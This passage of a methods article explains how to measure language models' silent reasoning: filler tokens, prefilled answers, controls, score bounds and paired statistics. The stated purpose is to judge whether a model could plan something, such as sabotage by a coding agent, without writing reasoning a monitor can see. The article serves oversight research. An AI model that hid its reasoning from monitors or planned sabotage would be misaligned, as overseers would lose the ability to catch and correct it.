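The prompt ends by asking for the final value of one variable, and the model must reply with just that number. The comment after each calculation works much like filler because it names the variable but not its value, but the model can use the comment's token positions to compute the new value before it reads the next line. In the chains of facts, by contrast, the starting point comes near the end of the question, so the model can't begin until it has read almost everything.

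The number of steps at which a model succeeds half the time was about four times as high for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as high as for GPT-4. The interface reported no reasoning tokens. The post's author concludes that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing.

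The author later found that shortcuts had inflated some of these results. On long chains with a single variable, Astra could predict the final value statistically without carrying out every step. The four-variable prompt printed in the post shows how this might work. All four of its divisions give 1 when rounded down to a whole number, so a model that always guessed 1 would get every division right. The prompt is also easier than its number of lines suggests. Five lines from the end, it sets d to b − 2 without using the old value of d, so most of the earlier work on d is irrelevant. Only 11 of the 20 calculations affect the answer, and the longest chain among them has 8 steps.

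Two revised versions avoid multiplication and division. One uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. These operations can produce any value, so the final result is much harder to guess. All the models scored lower on the revised versions, but Astra still did about three times as well as the others.

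Swaps allow another shortcut, because a model can combine them in pairs and get through 16 swaps in four rounds. Mixing addition with XOR makes this regrouping much harder, and the author considers a task of this kind the best test of purely serial calculation. If Astra's lead on that task holds up, it is the strongest sign so far that the model can do more steps in sequence without writing, not just more work in parallel.

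The result doesn't show that Astra's loops share a KV cache. The comments are all in the prompt, which providers normally process in parallel, and in that case even a shared cache would not let the comments add serial depth. Ordinary looping, or a model that needs fewer layers per step, could explain the result without a shared cache.

Depth and ability are therefore separate quantities, and a tester needs to know both. Sheffield and colleagues recommend calculating opaque serial depth alongside tests of no-CoT ability. Outsiders have Astra's test scores but not its number of loops or cache design, so they can't tell how much of its longer horizon comes from extra computation at each token.

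## How to fix the tokens before the answer

The right token allowance depends on whether the tester wants to measure what a model can do with no added tokens, the most it can do with fixed filler, or what it does when it is free to write. The results can be far apart. For example, a count to 500 raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. The scores with and without the count are both valid, but they are relevant to different safety questions.

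| Quantity | Tokens between question and answer | Safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | Only chat formatting and a short label | What can the model work out when it has to act at once? |
| Filler maximum | The fixed filler that helps it most | What could it work out without writing anything a monitor can use? |
| Free-writing score | Whatever the model writes | How much of its reasoning does it put into text in practice? |

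The bare score is the easiest to compare across models and years, because it leaves the tester little to choose.

The filler maximum matters when someone claims that a model can't do something without writing out its reasoning. Suppose the developer of a coding agent argues that the agent could not plan sabotage without writing out the plan. In use, the agent may read hundreds of tokens of tool output between learning something and acting on it, and a test without filler leaves out those extra tokens. Even the best result from many kinds of filler is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because an untried kind might work better.

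The free-writing score measures the model's behaviour when nobody forces it to be silent. Monitorability, which UK AISI defines as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system, depends partly on what the model writes under these conditions. For this score, the tester should not prefill or discard any replies, and should report the model's accuracy, how many tokens it wrote and how often its replies contained reasoning.

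Text that a model writes freely could help through its content or its length. Comparing it with filler of the same length can separate the two effects. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) used this comparison on concise and wordy versions of the same reasoning. The wordy versions did slightly better, and their advantage roughly tripled when the researchers removed the numbers from the text. Filler of the same length recovered none of that advantage, so the advantage came from the content.

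### Banning filler or maximising it

Banning filler keeps the test simple. The effect of filler depends on its type, its length and the solved examples, so two teams trying to maximise it could get different scores for the same model only because one searched more thoroughly. Filler can also disrupt the answer format. At least one gain, Qwen3-235B's on multiplication without examples, did not come from the model working on the question at the filler positions.

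But a ban doesn't affect all models equally, because only some of them benefit from filler. In the arithmetic test by Baherwani and colleagues, counting to 100 moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 from slightly behind DeepSeek V3.2 to clearly ahead of it. A ban would hide how well Sonnet can do with filler.

The two possible errors also have different consequences. If the score is too low, a developer may conclude that a model can't plan silently when it can, whereas a score that is too high leads to unnecessary monitoring. A tester whose result will support a claim of safety should therefore maximise filler. An agent that needs one particular kind of filler is unlikely to come across it at the crucial moment, but almost any kind helped Claude Opus 4.5, and a model can usually write some boilerplate of its own.

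The score without filler is better for tracking progress over the years, because a rise in the best score with filler could also mean that testers had found better filler. Testing several filler lengths, including none, gives both scores.

### A protocol for silent answers

The following steps are for the bare score and the filler maximum.

1. Count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, from the end of the question to the start of the answer. In tests by Brauer and colleagues, 50 dots came to 53 filler positions, probably because the label "Filler:" added a few. A number in a counting sequence took two tokens and a dot took one, so 25 numbers supplied about twice as many positions as 25 dots. This alone could explain why Kimi K2.5 scored higher with 25 numbers than with 25 dots. Baherwani and colleagues avoided the problem by adjusting the number of words in each kind of filler until all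 kinds had about the same number of tokens.

2. Put the filler after the question, so that it can attend to the question, and before the label "Answer:", so that the model doesn't just continue the filler.

3. Match the solved examples to the question. With filler, each example should contain the same kind and amount as the question, and without filler the examples should have none. The example problems themselves should stay the same. Otherwise a gain could come from better examples or from a format that the model finds less surprising.

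4. Keep the instructions the same. If only the prompts with filler announce it, the two conditions differ in two ways. The wording hardly mattered for Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics. It scored 51.1% when the prompt said the filler would give it space to process the problem, 51.1% when the prompt called the filler "distractor tokens", and 50.4% with no explanation. Other models may be more sensitive. One reader of these results suggested telling the model that there is a certain chance of filler after the problem, which would be true in every prompt.

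5. Prefill the label "Answer:" in the model's reply. This leaves no room for a preamble or open reasoning, so the tester has almost no replies to discard.

6. Prefer answers of one token, because the model can't use the first part of such an answer to work out the rest. Many tokenizers give every whole number up to 999 its own token, so a tester can often select arithmetic problems with answers in that range. Multiple-choice letters also work, but then the tester has to correct for guessing and vary the order of the options, since filler can change a model's preference for a letter. If longer answers are unavoidable, the results should state their length in tokens.

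7. Check that the interface reports zero hidden reasoning tokens for every reply. Setting the reasoning effort to low is not enough. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, this setting is just a line in the system prompt. The hidden reasoning is ordinary text that software sorts into a separate stream. A model can therefore reason at low effort, and a short visible reply doesn't rule this out. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately, and warns against assuming that a model will keep to a reasoning budget set in the prompt.

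8. Report accuracy over a range of filler lengths, such as 0, 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, a count to 10 gave Astra only about a sixth of the gain from a count to 500, so a test with only the short count would have missed most of the effect. If accuracy is still rising at the longest length, the maximum is probably higher than any score in the test. The late-2025 tests used full sweeps on Anthropic's models to choose one length per benchmark, then applied it to other companies' models too. Any model that does best at a different length would appear to gain less than it can.

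All conditions should run on the same installation of the model with the same sampling settings. The problems should be new to the model, because it can recall a memorised answer without reasoning, so filler wouldn't help. Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of the problems from several older competition sets without written reasoning, and its success rate didn't depend on how hard they were, which strongly suggests that the answers were in its training data. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one team reported no significant gain from filler for DeepSeek V3, but said it had not worried about whether the model had seen the test problems. Brauer and colleagues, who made new problems by combining facts at random and generating equations, found gains for the same model.

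### Room inside the question

The question also supplies token positions. "What is 4837 times 2659?" takes about a dozen tokens, while a competition problem may take 150. Adding 100 filler tokens multiplies the number of positions by about nine for the short question, but only by 1.7 for the long one. Baherwani and colleagues chose tersely worded tasks so that filler would substantially increase the amount of computation.

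A model can only work with what it has already read, so not every token in a question is useful for computing a given step. In "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", the model can look up Mozart's age at death while it reads "plus 93". In "What is 93 plus the age at which Mozart died?", it can't start the lookup until almost the last word. The relevant token count therefore starts where the model has the information needed for that step, which is usually later than the start of the question.

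The simplest way to equalise questions is to put the decisive information last in each one, followed by the same short ending. Background material can then vary in length without giving the model much extra room to work on the answer.

When the wording can't change, a tester can pad every question to the same total length. With a total of 200 tokens, a 12-token question gets 188 filler tokens and a 150-token question gets 50. This padding tends to overcompensate for short questions, because a filler token after the question is more useful than a token in the middle of it. The amount of filler also varies between questions, so it no longer counts as fixed filler, though the model can learn only the question's length from it.

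A better approach is to give every question so much filler that adding more no longer helps. The model then has enough tokens to work on both short and long questions, so any remaining difference in accuracy is more likely to reflect difficulty. This only works for the filler maximum. For a bare score, the tester can check how much length matters by placing an irrelevant sentence before the question in one version and after it in another. Both versions are the same length, but only a sentence after the question gives the model more tokens to work on it.

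### When the interface forbids prefill

Some providers don't allow prefills. The tester can still fix the filler by putting it and the label "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, as Brauer and colleagues do in their example prompts. However, this doesn't prevent the model from writing something before its answer.

The model reasons openly less often when it is given more solved examples with short answers, though this worked much better for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.6. The tester can also instruct the model to give the answer as its first token. Some interfaces can restrict the reply to a format such as a whole number, which is close to a prefill.

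Another option is to limit the reply to the length of the longest correct answer. If the model starts with an explanation, the limit cuts the reply off before the answer, and it counts as wrong. This lowers the score of a model that tends to explain itself, but the direction of the error is at least known.

The limit has to allow for the full answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a test in which raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse, because the lower limit had cut replies short. In another test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved none of 1,319 answers. A no-CoT test needs a far lower limit, but it can be set the same way, just above the measured length of complete answers.

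If some replies still contain open reasoning, the tester should report bounds on the true score instead of just discarding those replies. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. The model can silently solve 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, so its true silent accuracy is 50%. It reasons openly on 10% of the easy problems and 80% of the hard ones.

| Problems | Total | Open reasoning | Silent replies | Silent and correct |
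|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 5 | 45 | 36 |
| Hard | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 55 | 38 |

Discarding the 45 replies with open reasoning leaves 38 correct answers out of 55, or 69% instead of 50%.

The tester doesn't know how many of the 45 problems the model could have solved silently, but can calculate that the score would be 38 out of 100 if it could have solved none of them and 83 out of 100 if it could have solved them all. The true value of 50% lies within these bounds. The gap between the bounds in percentage points always equals the percentage of discarded replies, so discarding 2% of replies does little harm, while discarding 45% makes the score almost useless.

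By the same calculation, a prefill narrows the possible range of Opus 4.5's silent accuracy on all the nested arithmetic problems from 26–87% to 56.8–57.1%. The range is so wide without a prefill because the model often reasoned openly when it wrote its own counting sequence.

Bounds are also useful when replies go missing for other reasons. In the September tests of Astra, 7 of the 131 answers on a benchmark of shell commands had no usable score because the grader's output was unreadable. Astra got 85% of the remaining 124 right, so its score on the full set is between 80% and 86%.

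A tester can narrow the bounds by giving the model each problem several times and using the silent replies. Problems on which the model always reasons openly would remain unresolved. If the difficulty of each problem is known in advance, for example from other models' results, the tester can also score easy and hard problems separately. In the example, 36 of the 45 silent replies to easy problems are correct (80%), as are 2 of the 10 to hard problems (20%). Weighting the two groups equally gives the correct 50%. This assumes that silent replies are typical of their group, and real problems rarely divide neatly into two groups.

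### Controls for a gain from filler

A few extra conditions can test whether a gain comes from something other than work on the question at the filler positions.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same filler before the question | Whether a longer prompt or unusual text is enough |
| The same filler in scrambled order | Whether the number of positions alone explains the gain |
| Several types of filler with equal token counts | Whether the gain depends on one kind of content |
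| The filler instructions with no filler | Whether the model only responds to being told about extra room |
| A repeat of the baseline | How much scores vary by chance |

Filler before the question is an imperfect control because the question's tokens can attend to it, which may improve or worsen how the model processes the question. Even if filler before the question gives no gain, filler after it may help for some reason other than letting the model process the question at the filler tokens. With an open-weight model, attention masking can test directly whether the model uses those tokens this way.

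If scrambled filler helps less than ordered filler, the model may be using some of its capacity to process the strange sequence, or the scrambling may make the answer format less clear. The tester should check that scrambling hasn't changed the number of tokens.

It makes sense for the third control to include at least one number sequence, one list of words and one repeated symbol, because models can react very differently to them. Baherwani and colleagues compare the average gain across filler types with the standard deviation, which measures how much the types differ. In one multiplication setting with ten examples, all 17 types helped Qwen3-235B, by 2.1 points on average with a standard deviation of only 0.5, which suggests that the content hardly mattered there. With 100 filler tokens and twenty examples, the average was 0.1 and the standard deviation 1.0, so the differences between types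 were larger than the average gain over no filler.

### Picking the best of 17 fillers

Testing many types of filler and reporting only the best one tends to overstate the gain. Suppose all 17 types are useless, and each measured uplift has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 17 will still show an apparent gain of about 1.8 points on average, which is the expected maximum of 17 such errors.

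There is also a 35% chance that at least one useless type will show a gain of more than 1.96 points, the usual threshold for significance. With a single type, the chance is 2.5%.

An error of 1 point is realistic. Baherwani and colleagues' masking experiments compared Qwen3-235B with and without random-number filler five times, always on multiplication with ten examples. Before any masking, the gains were 3.6, 3.1, 0.8, 2.1 and 2.1 points. The average of 2.3 suggests a real effect, but a tester who ran only one comparison could have reported a gain anywhere from 0.8 to 3.6 points.

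The best remedy is to choose the filler on one set of problems and measure its gain on another. A useless filler that did well on the first set by chance has an expected gain of zero on the second. Splitting the existing problems in half raises the error on each half from 1 point to about 1.4, so it is better to generate more problems when possible. A tester who wants to use all the problems for both purposes can instead require a larger gain, which is about 3 points for 17 filler types under a standard correction.

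If a tester tries five filler lengths and none of them helps, the best one would still show a gain of about 1.2 points on average by chance. The best score from a sweep of filler lengths is therefore slightly too high unless the tester measures that length again on new problems.

The baseline also needs repeated runs. A sweep usually compares all types with the same baseline score, so the measured gains aren't fully independent. If that score happens to be a point too low, all 17 types look a point better than they are. Almost every type could then appear to help, and one unlucky score could be mistaken for strong evidence. Baherwani and colleagues give more weight to effects that recur across settings than to any single comparison, which is a sensible defence against this.

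### Comparing answers question by question

Many of the differences in filler tests are only a few points, so it helps to ask the same questions with and without filler and compare how the answer to each one changes. Some questions are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible, with or without filler, and this variation adds uncertainty if the tester compares only the two overall scores. Comparing question by question removes much of that uncertainty.

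DeepSeek V3's result on two-fact addition shows how this works. In the test by Brauer and colleagues, counting filler turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right and an estimated 84 from right to wrong. The full table would look about like this:

| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Right without filler | 233 | 84 |
| Wrong without filler | 135 | 1,048 |

McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed, here 135 + 84 = 219, because the other 1,281 don't favour either condition. If filler had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, so on average about 110 of the 219 would go from wrong to right, with a standard deviation of √219 / 2, or 7.4. The observed 135 is about 3.4 standard deviations higher. Chance would produce an imbalance this large, in either direction, about once in 2,000 tests.

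The usual formula for the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of answers that went from wrong to right, and c the number that went from right to wrong. With b = 135 and c = 84, the statistic is 51² / 219 = 11.9, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

The net gain is 51 answers, or 3.4 points, with a paired 95% interval of about 1.5 to 5.3 points. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would be 0.4 to 6.4 points, and the tester would need about 2.4 times as many questions to match the paired comparison's precision. Pairing made an even larger difference for Opus 4.5 on about 900 competition problems. A paired test of its six-point gain from filler gave a p-value of 0.0000004, while comparing the two overall scores would give roughly 0.01.

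When the model samples its answers at random, some would change even if the tester ran the same prompt twice, so filler may not have caused all 135 changes from wrong to right. McNemar's test allows for this because random changes should be equally common in both directions on average. The tester can estimate how many changes are random by repeating the run without filler and counting the answers that differ between the two runs. If about 80 answers changed in each direction, most of the changes in the table would be random and the real gain would be small.

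Pairing requires the results for each question, so a published test should include those along with the overall scores. It should also include the exact prompts so readers can count the tokens themselves.

With an open-weight model, the tester can also measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This detects changes too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one, but probability and accuracy don't always change together. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests with ten examples, adding digits of pi raised the average logarithm of this probability by 0.33, equivalent to making the correct answer about 1.4 times as likely, but accuracy went from 70.3% to 69.8%. The average logarithm is very sensitive to changes in very small probabilities. Raising a probability from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the logarithm for that question, but the model will still almost always get it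 wrong.
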